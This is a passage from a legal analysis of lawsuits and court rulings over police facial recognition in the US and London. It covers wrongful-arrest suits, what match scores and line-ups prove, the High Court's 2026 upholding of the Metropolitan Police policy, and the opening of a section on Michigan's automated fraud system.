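Woodruff had a stronger argument about her tattoo. The officer had read her criminal record, which listed a tattoo on her upper right arm, and had seen none on the woman in the video. Levy answered that the tattoo might have been small, faded or out of view, and that not telling the magistrate about it was at most negligent. It was in fact a large rose. Levy was rather generous to the officer, since at this stage a judge is supposed to read the evidence in favour of the side that stands to lose. But the result would probably have been the same, because a magistrate who knew about a tattoo of unknown size would still have had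 a victim who said he was sure.

Woodruff's lawyers made less of the victim's weaknesses as a witness. He had told police he might have been drugged, and the officer repeated this in the request because it implicated the woman in the robbery. But it was also a reason to doubt his memory of her face. The lawyers argued that the statement was false, to show that the woman in the video had committed no crime. If they had persuaded the judge, they would have made the man who identified their client more credible.

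Levy did not decide whether the search had tainted the line-up. The ACLU had argued that it had, but a judge generally may not rule on a point raised only by an outside organisation, and Woodruff's side had said in court in April 2025 that it was not adopting the argument. Levy still discussed the argument for several pages, called it compelling and found the arrest "troubling for many reasons". She added in a footnote that the officer would probably have had qualified immunity anyway, because nobody had pointed to an earlier case similar enough for the officer to have known that her conduct was unlawful.

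The ruling therefore does not establish that a match and a line-up together amount to probable cause, though police lawyers may well cite it as if it did. Woodruff does not seem to have appealed. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) cited the ruling in its *Ohio v. Tolbert brief* (2026), filed that April, without mentioning an appeal, which lawyers would normally do if there were one.

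### What a line-up adds to a lookalike

The ACLU's argument starts from the undisputed rule that an eyewitness identification can supply probable cause only if it is reliable. A line-up works as a check when police suspected the person for some reason other than their face, such as a phone record or a fingerprint. If that suspect is innocent, the witness has no particular reason to choose them over the other five people in it. Facial recognition software removes this protection, because an innocent person it selects will look like the culprit.

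Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose a suspect is 20% likely to be guilty before the line-up, and a witness who sees the real culprit there chooses them 70% of the time. Suppose also that the witness chooses an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time and an innocent lookalike 50% of the time.

| Innocent suspects would be | Guilty and chosen | Innocent and chosen | Chance of guilt once chosen |
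|---|---|---|---|
| No more like the culprit than the other five | 20% × 70% = 14% | 80% × 10% = 8% | 14 ÷ 22 = 64% |
| Lookalikes found by software | 20% × 70% = 14% | 80% × 50% = 40% | 14 ÷ 54 = 26% |

The same choice by the same witness raises the chance of guilt from 20% to 64% in the first case, but only to 26% in the second. Nobody knows the true figures for a given witness, and American courts have never set a percentage for probable cause. But an officer who treats the second identification like the first will greatly overestimate the chance of guilt.

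The victim in Woodruff's case had spent hours with the culprit, so he had a better chance than most of rejecting a lookalike. That makes his mistake more worrying for cases in which the witness had only a glimpse. In all three Detroit arrests that led to suits, the person viewing the photographs chose the one the software had led police to.

Better line-ups would help a little. Robert Williams's expert on eyewitness identification explained that witnesses choose an innocent suspect more often when the other photographs look less like the culprit. Police could presumably find closer matches in the same search results, although one of them might then be the culprit. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics that drafts model legal principles, recommends holding a line-up only when police already have "a substantial basis" for suspecting the person. Since the Williams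 settlement, Detroit has required independent evidence before a line-up.

### The Kentucky ruling

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, alleging that Kilmer had relied on facial recognition alone. Osorio says that under the department's policy, a match is only an investigative lead. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

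Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Like Officer Oliver, Kilmer had a warrant, but Meredith saw "good reason" to think nobody would have issued it if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

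Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, arguing that Osorio had not shown a breach of clearly established law. Meredith rejected the defence, but Kilmer can raise it again once there is evidence.

| | Woodruff | Osorio |
|---|---|---|
| What pointed to the plaintiff | A match, then the victim's choice from a line-up | A match alone, as he alleges |
| Stage of the case | Summary judgment | Motion to dismiss |
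| Facts before the judge | Documents and sworn testimony | The plaintiff's allegations, which the judge had to assume were true |
| Alleged gap in the warrant request | The photograph's age, the tattoo and the pregnancy | How the detective identified the suspect |
| Qualified immunity | Likely, according to a footnote | Refused at this stage |

### Line-up, stage or law

Differences in the law explain little of why the outcomes differed. Michigan and Kentucky are both in the Sixth Circuit, so the same federal appeals court's rulings bind both judges. Each judge asked whether a full and honest request would still have justified the arrest.

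The stage of the case matters more. Osorio has not yet had to prove anything. Discovery might show that Kilmer had other evidence, such as a bank employee's description, which would make Osorio's case look more like Woodruff's. Her suit also got past this stage before it failed. If the records confirm that Kilmer had only the facial recognition match, Osorio should survive summary judgment too, whereas the victim's identification would have counted against Woodruff at any stage.

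The line-up and her lawyers' decision not to challenge it therefore best explain why Woodruff's suit failed. Levy accepted the line-up as evidence because only people outside the case asked her not to. If Woodruff had adopted the ACLU's argument, she would have had a reasonable chance of a ruling that her arrest was unlawful, though probably not of damages, given the footnote on immunity. Levy could also have ruled on immunity alone, without deciding whether the arrest was lawful.

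The two judges ruled differently on immunity because they were answering different questions. Levy looked for an earlier case in which an officer had relied on facial recognition followed by a line-up, as this officer had, and found none. The plaintiff before Meredith alleged an arrest based on a facial recognition match alone and a warrant request that hid this. Courts have long held that an officer may not mislead a magistrate about the basis for an arrest, whatever technology produced the suspect's name. The more closely a complaint fits that rule, the less it matters that the software is new. A department's written policy that a match is only a lead does not settle the constitutional question, but it makes it harder for the officer to claim ignorance.

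Osorio's ruling may help later plaintiffs. Levy noted that judges in the Sixth Circuit may consider decisions of other courts within it when they decide whether a right is clearly established. Anyone arrested in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky or Tennessee after November 2026 on a facial recognition match alone can cite Osorio's ruling. But it is a single trial judge's ruling on untested allegations, and the Supreme Court requires either controlling law or a "robust consensus" of other cases.

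The two rulings also give police a bad incentive. A detective who has only a match has reason to fear a lawsuit, and the easiest protection is to show the photograph to a witness. That would turn a case like Osorio's into one like Woodruff's without making it any more likely that the suspect is guilty. Until a court rules on lookalike line-ups, only local rules such as Detroit's restrict this practice.

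### What a "93%" match means

Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers, Florida, sued on 10 June 2026 over his arrest on a charge of trying to lure a child under twelve at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) says police let an error-prone system "stand in for an investigation". The facial recognition software had reportedly rated him a 93% match.

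A figure like this is a similarity score on the manufacturer's own scale, not the probability that Dillon was the man in the picture. To turn the score into a probability, an investigator would need to know how often the software gives that score to photographs of two different people, how many photographs it searched, and whether they included one of the culprit. The last of these is usually unknown.

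Suppose only one in a million pairs of photographs of different people scores 93% or higher, and the culprit's own photograph always does. This would be very good software. The table shows how strong a single match at that level would be as evidence.

| Photographs searched | False matches to expect | Chance that a given match is right, if the culprit is on file | If the culprit is not on file |
|---|---|---|---|
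| 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 ÷ 1.1 = 91% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% | 0% |
| 5,000,000 | 5 | 1 ÷ 6 = 17% | 0% |

The score is the same in every row. A larger database makes it more likely that the culprit is on file, which is why police want one, but it also contains more lookalikes.

Within one product, a higher score is still better evidence than a lower one, and an analyst who sees several candidates with nearly equal scores has good reason to distrust the top match. But a magistrate cannot tell from the score how likely the suspect is to be guilty. In a 2024 ruling that the ACLU quoted, a Minnesota judge made the same point, describing the software as "designed to produce possibilities".

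A model policy for police forces from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet requires facial recognition software to meet a minimum accuracy for every demographic group in laboratory tests by the US government's standards institute, and leaves the number blank. Such a rule can keep inaccurate software out of police stations. But if a force set the minimum at 99%, that would not make any particular match 99% certain, because the test averages over many searches, usually with better photographs than the police have.

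### The Florida and North Dakota suits

Dillon's suit may depend less on the score than on what else the police knew. According to the ACLU of Florida, he lived five hours' drive from the restaurant and had told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A search of a number-plate camera database found no sign of his car near the restaurant. If the officers had all this before they sought a warrant and left it out, then Dillon, unlike Woodruff, can point to an omission that they knew about and that a magistrate would have found hard to ignore.

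They also had time to check the 2023 match, since the arrest came eight months later, as Waagmeester (2026) reported in *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*. Payne (2026) puts the financial cost to a wrongly arrested father at $45,000 in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, and finds failures at nearly every step of the justice system.

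Dillon is suing the city of Jacksonville Beach, two individuals and the sheriff of Jacksonville. His first complaint also named the sheriff of Pinellas County, but the amended version published by the ACLU does not. He wants changes to police policy as well as damages. For a judge to order the policy changes, he will have to show that he is likely to suffer the same wrong again, an obstacle Williams avoided by settling. The claims against the city and the sheriff's office also matter because qualified immunity does not protect either of them.

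Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, alleges that she was detained for much longer than Robert Williams. US Marshals arrested her after facial recognition software picked her out as a suspect in North Dakota bank thefts. She says she had never been to that state. Agraz (2026) reports that she was jailed for nearly six months, though press accounts differ. On 15 September 2026 she sued the city of Fargo and a detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million.

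Lipps says that investigators pursued her despite evidence that she was in Tennessee when the thefts took place. This could help her more than it would have helped Woodruff, because North Dakota is in a different circuit, the Eighth. In *Kuehl v. Burtis* (1999), the Eighth Circuit wrote that probable cause does not exist when "minimal further investigation" would have exonerated the suspect, and it refused immunity to an officer who had ignored plain evidence of innocence. Woodruff's lawyers wrongly attributed the statement about probable cause to the Sixth Circuit.

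*Kuehl* concerned an arrest without a warrant, so Fargo's lawyers can argue that it does not apply if the Marshals had one. It still gives Lipps a much better starting point than Woodruff had. Osorio's ruling will help Lipps and Dillon less, because it comes from another circuit and police had arrested both of them before Meredith wrote it.

Both suits are new, and the accounts above are the plaintiffs' allegations. They add to a growing number of known cases; CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The police do not always run the search themselves. Fan (2025), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, begins with Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr., whom a company's software wrongly matched to an armed robber.

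### Arteaga and the right to see the search

Defendants can also examine a facial recognition search in criminal court, where they do not have to overcome qualified immunity. They can ask for the details while the charge is still pending, when the information might prevent a conviction. But it is hard to find out that a search took place. Criminal Legal News warns in *Digital Parallel Construction* that officers may present software output as their own observation. A judge would then have no reason to ask about a database.

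Francisco Arteaga, the New Jersey robbery defendant whose request for the source code and error rates succeeded in 2023, did know that police had used facial recognition. According to Ifrah Law's *Robocop Finds His Man but Man Gets Robocop's Instruction Manual*, detectives sent a still from grainy video to a New Jersey intelligence centre, where an investigator could not provide a match but offered to try again with a better picture. The detectives instead sent all their footage to the New York police, who identified Arteaga as a "possible match".

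This may be innocent, since the New York police had more footage to choose a still from. But a match on the second attempt is weaker evidence if the first analyst thought the picture too poor to use, and jurors who hear only about the second attempt cannot take that into account. Testing the New York software would not reveal the first attempt, so the defence needs the history of the search as well as the error rate.

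The New Jersey judges also accepted the argument about line-ups that Levy later did not rule on. They wrote that if the software's suggestion is wrong, the photographs would "leave the witness with no actual perpetrator to choose". They used this point to explain why Arteaga needed the information, but did not rule that such a line-up can never support an arrest. Their decision came four months after Woodruff's arrest and in another state, so Officer Oliver could not have taken it as a warning.

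Disclosure would have been valuable in Woodruff's case. After more than a year of litigation, the judge still had no evidence of how an analyst had rejected 72 other people, whereas Arteaga's lawyers won access to the scores. American discovery gives lawyers strong powers to obtain evidence, but they have to ask for it and then put it before the judge.

Arteaga had to fight for details of the facial recognition search. Fan proposes that prosecutors routinely tell defendants before trial about facial recognition identifications and disclose how police obtained them, and that experts be allowed to explain to juries how the searches go wrong. Kentucky's model policy at least requires police to keep records of every facial recognition examination, in line with the rules on evidence that favours the defendant. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches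 in arrest warrants, ID Tech reported.

### Tolbert and the warrant that left out the search

In Ohio, a judge's ruling on facial recognition put a murder prosecution at risk. Cleveland police had video of a shooting and were watching nearby street cameras when they saw a man they thought looked like the gunman. A convenience store camera had filmed his face at the till. Police got that video and searched for a match with Clearview's software, which gave them the name Qeyeon Tolbert. They then got a search warrant without telling the judge who issued it that the name had come from facial recognition.

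The trial judge threw out what they found, ruling that there had been no probable cause. According to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*, a detective testified that the man in the store had the same "build, hair style, clothing and walking characteristics" as the gunman. The software played no part in that comparison, which was the weakest step in the case, so even a perfect algorithm would not have strengthened it. The software may well have been right that the man in the store was Tolbert, but he could still have been a customer who happened to dress like the killer.

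The state appealed in 2025. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Leon* (1984), prosecutors can often keep evidence from a defective warrant if the police relied on it in good faith, but not if an officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge. Defence lawyers argued in NACDL's *State v. Tolbert brief* that the detective had done so. Woodruff's suit failed essentially the same test, and Osorio's has passed it so far. In a damages suit, an officer who misled the judge may have to pay the person he arrested. In a criminal case, the prosecution loses its evidence, which gives police a more immediate reason to describe a search honestly.

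It can also let a guilty person go free, so judges have good reason to apply the test carefully. After the 2025 appeal, Tolbert was before the appeals court again in April 2026, under a new case number, and the NACDL filed another brief.

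## London, 2024 to 2026: the rewritten police policy is upheld

Shaun Thompson brought a claim against London's Metropolitan Police after officers mistook him for somebody else, as had happened to the plaintiffs in the American suits. While the case was under way, the force replaced its policy on live facial recognition and paid Thompson a settlement. The rest of the case was therefore about the new policy, and no judge ruled on what the officers had done to him. The High Court upheld that policy on 21 April 2026.

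### Matched to his brother

Thompson, a 39-year-old Black Londoner, volunteers with Street Fathers, whose members patrol areas affected by youth violence. On 23 February 2024, police stopped him after he walked past their cameras near London Bridge and the software matched him to his brother. The brother was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for his arrest for breaching bail. He had been on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson.

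*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) records that the officers doubted they had the right man. They still questioned Thompson and made him prove who he was, and they threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. They stopped after checking his brother's entry on the national police computer. Thompson also had a picture of his passport on his phone.

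Big Brother Watch, whose director Silkie Carlo brought the case with him, says officers also checked him for scars and tattoos and held him for over 20 minutes. The local news site Inside Croydon (2026) reported that police had arrested him, but he says only that they detained him and threatened to arrest him.

Brothers are hard for this kind of software to tell apart. The force has since raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.64, but the judgment does not give the brothers' similarity score, so it is unclear whether the change would have prevented the alert. The officers' check worked only partly, because they noticed that the match might be wrong but left it to Thompson to prove it.

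### How the stop dropped out of the case

Thompson and Carlo sued on 24 May 2024. They argued that the force's policy set too few limits on who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go, the two faults the Court of Appeal had found in the Cardiff case. Eleven days later the force asked them to pause the claim while it reviewed the policy. It accepted that parts of the policy were unclear and might look more permissive than intended. The claimants refused, but a judge granted the pause, and the force published its new policy on 11 September 2024.

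The claimants then amended their claim to challenge the new policy. In December they agreed to withdraw their complaints about the old one, on terms that included a payment to Thompson. The agreement was sensible, since a ruling on a defunct policy would have been of little use to anyone else, but it left undecided whether officers may threaten to arrest someone who refuses to give fingerprints after a doubtful alert.

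The force decided on 14 March 2024 to hold a review, three weeks after the stop and ten weeks before the claim, so the timing only partly supports Big Brother Watch's statement that the legal action drove the change in policy. The claim may still have influenced what the force wrote. The new policy lets police list a vulnerable person or a victim of serious crime if specific intelligence suggests that the person will be near the cameras, although the campaigners say it removed "victims" and people at "risk of harm" from the watchlists.

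Carlo's complaint, unlike Thompson's, was about the cameras' effect on her own behaviour. She had stayed away from a demonstration at the King's coronation because police announced that they would use the cameras there, and she avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for the same reason. The force still accepted that both claimants were "victims" for the purposes of a human rights claim.

### Three permitted uses

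The September 2024 policy allows live facial recognition in three situations, called use cases. Each has its own rules on location and the watchlist.

| Use case | Where the cameras may go | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspots | A crime hotspot or missing-person hotspot, or access routes within about 300 metres | At a crime hotspot: suspects in the main local types of crime or in serious crime, people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders, and offenders under public protection arrangements. At a missing-person hotspot: everyone the force is seeking as missing |
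| Protective security | In or near critical national infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence indicates a likely threat to safety | Similar categories, plus people with terrorism or national security convictions and people banned from transport sites |
| Specific intelligence | A place where intelligence suggests that a particular person is likely to be | That person, if suspected of serious crime, wanted by the courts, under public protection arrangements, missing, vulnerable or a victim of serious crime |

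The police used the cameras at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 and at Heathrow Airport that November, both under the protective security rules. The legal argument was almost entirely about crime hotspots.

For each crime hotspot, officers must choose the main types of offending there from the policy's list of eleven, and their choices determine some of the names on the watchlist. The list includes terrorism and sexual offences, but also theft, criminal damage, and bail and immigration offences, so police can use the cameras to look for suspected shoplifters.

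An officer who wants a deployment fills in a form and attaches assessments of its effects on the community, equality and data protection. A senior officer must then decide whether the deployment is proportionate, which depends on whether it is likely to achieve its purpose, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the benefits justify the effect on people's rights. The policy requires this officer to take particular care near places such as clinics, schools and places of worship, and to consider whether the cameras might deter people from protesting. The commander at the scene can halt the deployment at any time.

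The policy also says that officers should not normally treat an alert alone as enough for an arrest and should make further enquiries first. This probably would not have spared Thompson much, because the officers who stopped him did make further enquiries, mostly by questioning him.

### The top quarter of the map

The policy defines a crime hotspot as a small area, about 300 to 500 metres across, where the crime rate or the rate at which crime is rising is in the top quarter for the local police command area. Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police director responsible for the technology, explained in a witness statement how the force works this out. It has laid a fixed grid of hexagons over the map of London. Each side is 200 metres long, which makes each cell about ten hectares. The force scores every cell on:

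- the number of crimes over three years
- the harm those crimes did, using the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which gives more weight to serious offences
- the number of days on which crimes occurred

It then adjusts each cell's score based on those of the surrounding cells. Without this step, a dangerous street corner where three hexagons meet might not qualify, because its crimes would be split between them.

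This method is reasonably hard for an individual officer to manipulate. But a top-quarter rule ranks places only against others in the same command area, so every area has hotspots, however safe it is. If crime halved everywhere in London, just as many cells would qualify. Londoners can learn from the rule roughly how police choose a location, but it sets no minimum level of crime that would justify scanning everyone who walks through.

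The policy's definition of a hotspot refers to "crime data and/or MPS intelligence reporting and/or operational experience" and doesn't mention the hexagons either. The force could presumably change its scoring method without changing that definition.

### Why the policy passed

Thompson and Carlo accepted that police have the power to use live facial recognition. They argued that the policy gave officers so much discretion that the scanning did not meet Article 8's requirement to be in accordance with the law. They made the same argument under Articles 10 and 11, which protect freedom of expression and assembly, and both sides agreed that one answer would decide the issue for all three articles.

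Holgate and Farbey held that a broad discretion can be lawful if its use is governed by rules and not by officers' "whim, caprice, malice, predilection", in the words of an earlier judge. They cited *Gillan v United Kingdom*, in which the European Court of Human Rights condemned a power that let officers stop and search people on a hunch, without suspecting them of anything. In a later case, the UK Supreme Court upheld a search power that officers could use only for a limited time, in a defined area and with recorded reasons.

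The Cardiff policy had failed because it did not clearly limit who could be put on a watchlist or where the cameras could be used. The London policy has written criteria for both, and the judges called it "a long way from *Bridges*". They also found it telling that the claimants' barrister, Dan Squires, who had also represented Ed Bridges, did not name any specific missing safeguard.

Squires argued that "operational experience" was too vague a basis for choosing a hotspot. The judges replied that the phrase meant the force's collective knowledge of policing London, which still had to show that crime in the area was in the top quarter. That reading is fair but slightly generous. The policy's repeated "and/or" seems to let the force rely on experience alone, and the judges did not say how anyone would check such an assessment.

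He also argued that people on a watchlist did not need to have any connection to the place where it was used. A man who lived and committed crimes in south-west London could be on the list for a deployment in the north-east. The force's barrister accepted that three of the five categories for crime hotspots had no link to the location: people suspected of serious crime, people wanted by the courts, and offenders under public protection arrangements. The judges saw no problem with this, reasoning that if the police were going to scan the crowd anyway, adding these names would not intrude any further on innocent people.

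This is right about the scanning but leaves out the extra false alerts that a longer list produces, which appear in laboratory results mentioned in the judgment. Thompson's stop shows the problem, because his brother was on the list as a person wanted by a court, one of the three categories with no link to the location.

The judges relied heavily on the proportionality check as a safeguard covering every deployment. Squires said it merely restated the law and asked officers to follow it. The judges disagreed, because the policy gives practical examples and takes officers through the decision in stages. The only application form they saw was blank, so they could examine the questions the force asks its officers, but not the answers or how often a senior officer had refused an application. This evidence was enough to decide whether the rules were clear, but it does not show that the check works.

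The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, intervened to argue that the technology had become more intrusive since *Bridges* and so needed stricter rules. The judges were not persuaded that anything important had changed. Big Brother Watch says the force scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025, more than eight times the estimate for the whole Cardiff trial. But Holgate and Farbey cited the Court of Appeal's refusal in *Bridges* to give negligible intrusions more weight for being numerous.

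### The evidence the judges refused

Carlo gave five witness statements. She had watched many deployments since 2017, including the one at which police stopped Thompson, but the judges found that most of her first statement was opinion. She could not give opinions as an expert because she was campaigning against the policy. The judges refused to admit her third and fifth statements, and said they would have given the third no weight anyway.

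The fifth included a first-hand account of police stopping passers-by for covering their faces near the cameras. Carlo said that an officer had admitted people were entitled to do this but had called it suspicious. The judges excluded this evidence because it concerned how officers behaved, and the claim challenged only the wording of the policy.

They also refused the reports of Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, who had estimated how much of London the hotspot rule covered. Chiswick objected that his first estimate for the new policy included private gardens and the River Thames. He recalculated using only roads and paths, and the force produced its own figures.

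| Estimate | Crime hotspots | Including access routes | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utley, first estimate | 47% | 85% | The whole area the force polices |
| Utley, second estimate | 52% | 62% | Roads, tracks and paths |
| Metropolitan Police, all land | 25% | not given | London |
| Metropolitan Police, usable places only | 7.6% | not given | London |

The force's 7.6% figure makes the rule look much stricter than it is. It divides the parts of hotspots where police could put a camera by the whole of London, including the buildings and water where they never could. A better measure would divide the usable places in hotspots by all the usable places in London. If public space is spread fairly evenly, the force's own figures imply a share of around 25%.

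Utley's figure for hotspots is still about twice that. One possible reason is that an area can qualify by having either a lot of crime or rapidly rising crime. If the two were unrelated, 44% of cells would be in the top quarter on at least one of them (1 − 0.75 × 0.75). The scoring that Chiswick described seems to measure only the amount and seriousness of crime. If so, the force currently uses the cameras more narrowly than its policy allows. The judges did not try to explain the gap.

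They refused the reports for several reasons. Utley had looked at only one part of the policy. The claimants said that police could pick virtually any crowded place, but their solicitors had never asked him to study how crowded the hotspots were. Chiswick had evidence on crowding. The cameras scanned about 97 faces a minute at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush and about nine a minute in Thornton Heath, though both were hotspots. Tower Bridge and Tate Modern are busy but did not qualify as hotspots.

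The judges' main reason was that no percentage could settle the legal question, because the test is whether the rules prevent arbitrary decisions. In their view, a policy covering most of London might pass that test and one covering a small area might fail it. They were mostly right but went a little too far in saying there is "no inherent link" between area and lawfulness. If a rule on location excluded almost nowhere, officers would in effect choose for themselves, and a map would be the obvious way to prove it. Utley's figure of 62% is well short of showing that.

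The judges also criticised the police. They refused Chiswick's third statement, which answered Utley and Carlo, and compared the exchange of evidence to a game of ping-pong. They repeated an earlier warning that judges rarely need expert evidence in judicial review. A claimant who wants to use statistics about how a system works will therefore have to bring a claim that depends on them, such as a claim that the system is disproportionate or breaches the public sector equality duty.

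### What the claimants did not argue

Thompson and Carlo told the judges that they were raising no issue of proportionality, so the judges did not have to weigh the arrests the cameras lead to against the scanning of millions of people. The Court of Appeal in *Bridges* had left that argument open for challenges to a general policy, such as this one. The claimants probably omitted it because Bridges himself had lost on it, and because a ruling that the rules were too vague would have invalidated the whole policy without any weighing of its benefits.

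The claimants did not rely on the equality duty either, although Bridges had won one of his three grounds on it. Squires suggested that the police might use the cameras disproportionately in areas with large ethnic minority populations, but the judges said he had "no more than faintly asserted" it. Arguing that the software was biased would have been harder than in Cardiff, because the Metropolitan Police had commissioned an independent test. But a test of the software does not show whether the force uses its cameras more often in some communities than in others.

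Nobody argued that the policy broke data protection law, so the judges did not consider whether the scanning was "strictly necessary". The Information Commissioner had tried to raise that question in the *Bridges* appeal, but no appeal court has ruled on it.

The claimants raised the possible reuse of watchlists too late. The force's records for 2023 and 2024 showed lists of exactly the same length, each with 10,000 to 17,000 names, at different locations. The judges agreed that this was hard to explain as coincidence. If the force was reusing lists, it was not tailoring them to each location, as the new policy at least partly requires. But the claimants had not included the point in their written case, and the judges said it concerned how the force applied the policy. Some of the records also predate the policy.

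The judges declined to consider permanent cameras as well, saying that this "would involve speculation". Linking such cameras to the wider CCTV network was still hypothetical, but "speculation" is an odd word for the cameras themselves, since the judges mentioned in the same paragraph that the force had recently installed a permanent system in Croydon, in south London.

### Victory or narrow ruling

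Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, called the judgment "a significant and important victory for public safety", Twickenham Nub News reported. Police Professional's *MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR* (2026) said the court had recognised that the policy contained "clear, precise and effective safeguards". The judges called the proportionality guidance an effective safeguard specifically against arbitrary decisions. They did not find that it prevents misidentification, and said expressly that they were not judging the technology's merits.

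William Page of Birmingham Law School, writing for the media law blog Inforrm, thinks the claim was surprisingly narrow and left the main questions unanswered. He lists discrimination, the reuse of watchlists and future uses of the cameras, and notes that the judges did not consider whether the scanning was necessary.

The Commissioner has the better argument about the law the judges had to apply. *Bridges* required police forces to publish clear rules on whom they could look for and where they could use the cameras, and the Metropolitan Police did so. Because the earlier judges had asked for clarity, it would have been unfair to fail the policy for having broad rules. But Page is right about how far the ruling goes. It gives the police a strong answer to claims that their rules are too vague, but very little protection against a claim that they scan too many people for too little benefit.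 The ruling also shows how a force can satisfy the *Bridges* test while using the cameras far more than South Wales Police did.

Thompson said on the day of the judgment that he had decided to appeal, according to Big Brother Watch, which began raising money for the appeal. By early December 2026 there was no public report of permission to appeal or of a hearing. The ruling stands unless an appeal succeeds. Bridges also lost in the High Court before winning on appeal, but the policy in his case had obvious gaps. Thompson would probably have to persuade the appeal judges that the hotspot rule hardly limits the police at all, and he could not use Utley's figures unless the judges agreed to admit them.

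### Lamp posts and phones

Lawyers expected the ruling to lead to more use of the cameras, according to Pinsent Masons' *Facial recognition ruling opens door to wider police deployment*. In June 2026 the force said it would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Rowley said policing would fail "if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", as quoted in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

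The plan followed a six-month pilot in Croydon, where the force attached cameras to lamp posts and other structures and monitored them remotely, with officers nearby to stop people. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people, whereas Cardiff's semi-permanent cameras led to none. The figures do not show how many of the 173 people police would have found without the cameras. They also do not show what those people were wanted for, apart from a registered sex offender who received a two-year sentence.

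Crow's Nest, a newsletter that summarises press reports, said in October that Oxford Street would get permanent cameras in December (*Met Police deploys live facial recognition*, 2026). The following month the Home Office announced live facial recognition in Westminster and Croydon as part of a campaign against knife crime, according to the newsletter's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026).

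A fixed camera does not necessarily break the 2024 policy, because officers could still apply for each period of scanning, choose a new watchlist and switch the camera off in between. But a senior officer may find it harder to refuse a deployment when the equipment is already in place, and people who work on Oxford Street cannot easily avoid the camera. Page argues that the force should amend the policy, which he says mainly addresses mobile deployments.

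In November the force also began a six-month trial that lets 100 officers identify people on the spot with their phones (Privacy International, 2026). An officer can photograph a suspect without needing their consent, and the software compares the picture with a million custody photographs, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026). This is close to retrospective facial recognition, except that the officer takes the picture just before the search and the person is still present.

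The April ruling does not cover these searches, because it concerned a policy for cameras that scan crowds against a watchlist. The risks also differ. The database is about 60 times as long as the watchlists used in London in January 2026, so at the same threshold an innocent person would be far more likely to match somebody in it. But officers search for one person at a time, using a picture taken at close range, and can compare the result with the person in front of them. A phone search might have cleared Thompson quickly. If the database held his brother's custody photograph, the search might instead have repeated the wrong match, and the officers could have taken this as confirmation.

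Big Brother Watch (2026) objects that people in Britain do not generally have to identify themselves to the police. It says that Black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of the uses of this technology in South Wales but 7% of the population. The figures do not show whether officers stop people from these groups more often or are more likely to scan them once stopped. Either would be worrying, but they would need different remedies.

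The Home Office also plans to use live facial recognition for immigration enforcement, including in administrative rather than criminal cases. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports that the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in Britain, warned that mistakes in immigration records could cause the system to flag the wrong people. Mistakes of this kind led to wrongful detentions in Buenos Aires. The Home Office has published a separate policy for this use, which the High Court has not examined.

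### A law to replace the policies

The government had started work on national rules before the High Court's judgment. The Home Office ran its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) from December 2025 to 12 February 2026 and promised to respond within 12 weeks. Its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), came out on 4 November, about six months late.

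On the same day, the Home Office promised new laws, "tough new safeguards" and an independent watchdog to oversee how police use this and future technologies, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the Police Reform Bill would do this. The bill would cover law enforcement and some safeguarding work in England and Wales, and businesses would get a separate code. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these systems, supports the framework but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards.

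An Act could settle questions that the claimants in London left out, such as which offences justify scanning a crowd and whether cameras may be permanent. It could also make the police harder to challenge, because British courts can quash a police force's policy but cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, only declare it incompatible with human rights. Campaigners therefore have good reason to care more about the wording of the bill than about the appeal. Big Brother Watch wants police to halt new deployments until Parliament has passed a law, but the Oxford Street cameras are due to start scanning Christmas shoppers before then.

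## Benefits, visas, hiring and chatbots: suits over other systems, 2015 to 2026

A system that sorts benefit claims, visa applications or job applications is harder to notice than a police stop. The applicant usually receives only a letter or an email, and can seldom tell whether an official or a computer made the decision. People have still sued over such systems, at first mostly against governments and more recently against the companies that make the software.

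### Michigan's automated fraud accusations

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. MiDAS looked for people who had drawn unemployment benefits while earning a wage and accused them of fraud, in most cases without any official examining the file. It followed fixed rules written by programmers, some of them bad, and did not use machine learning.

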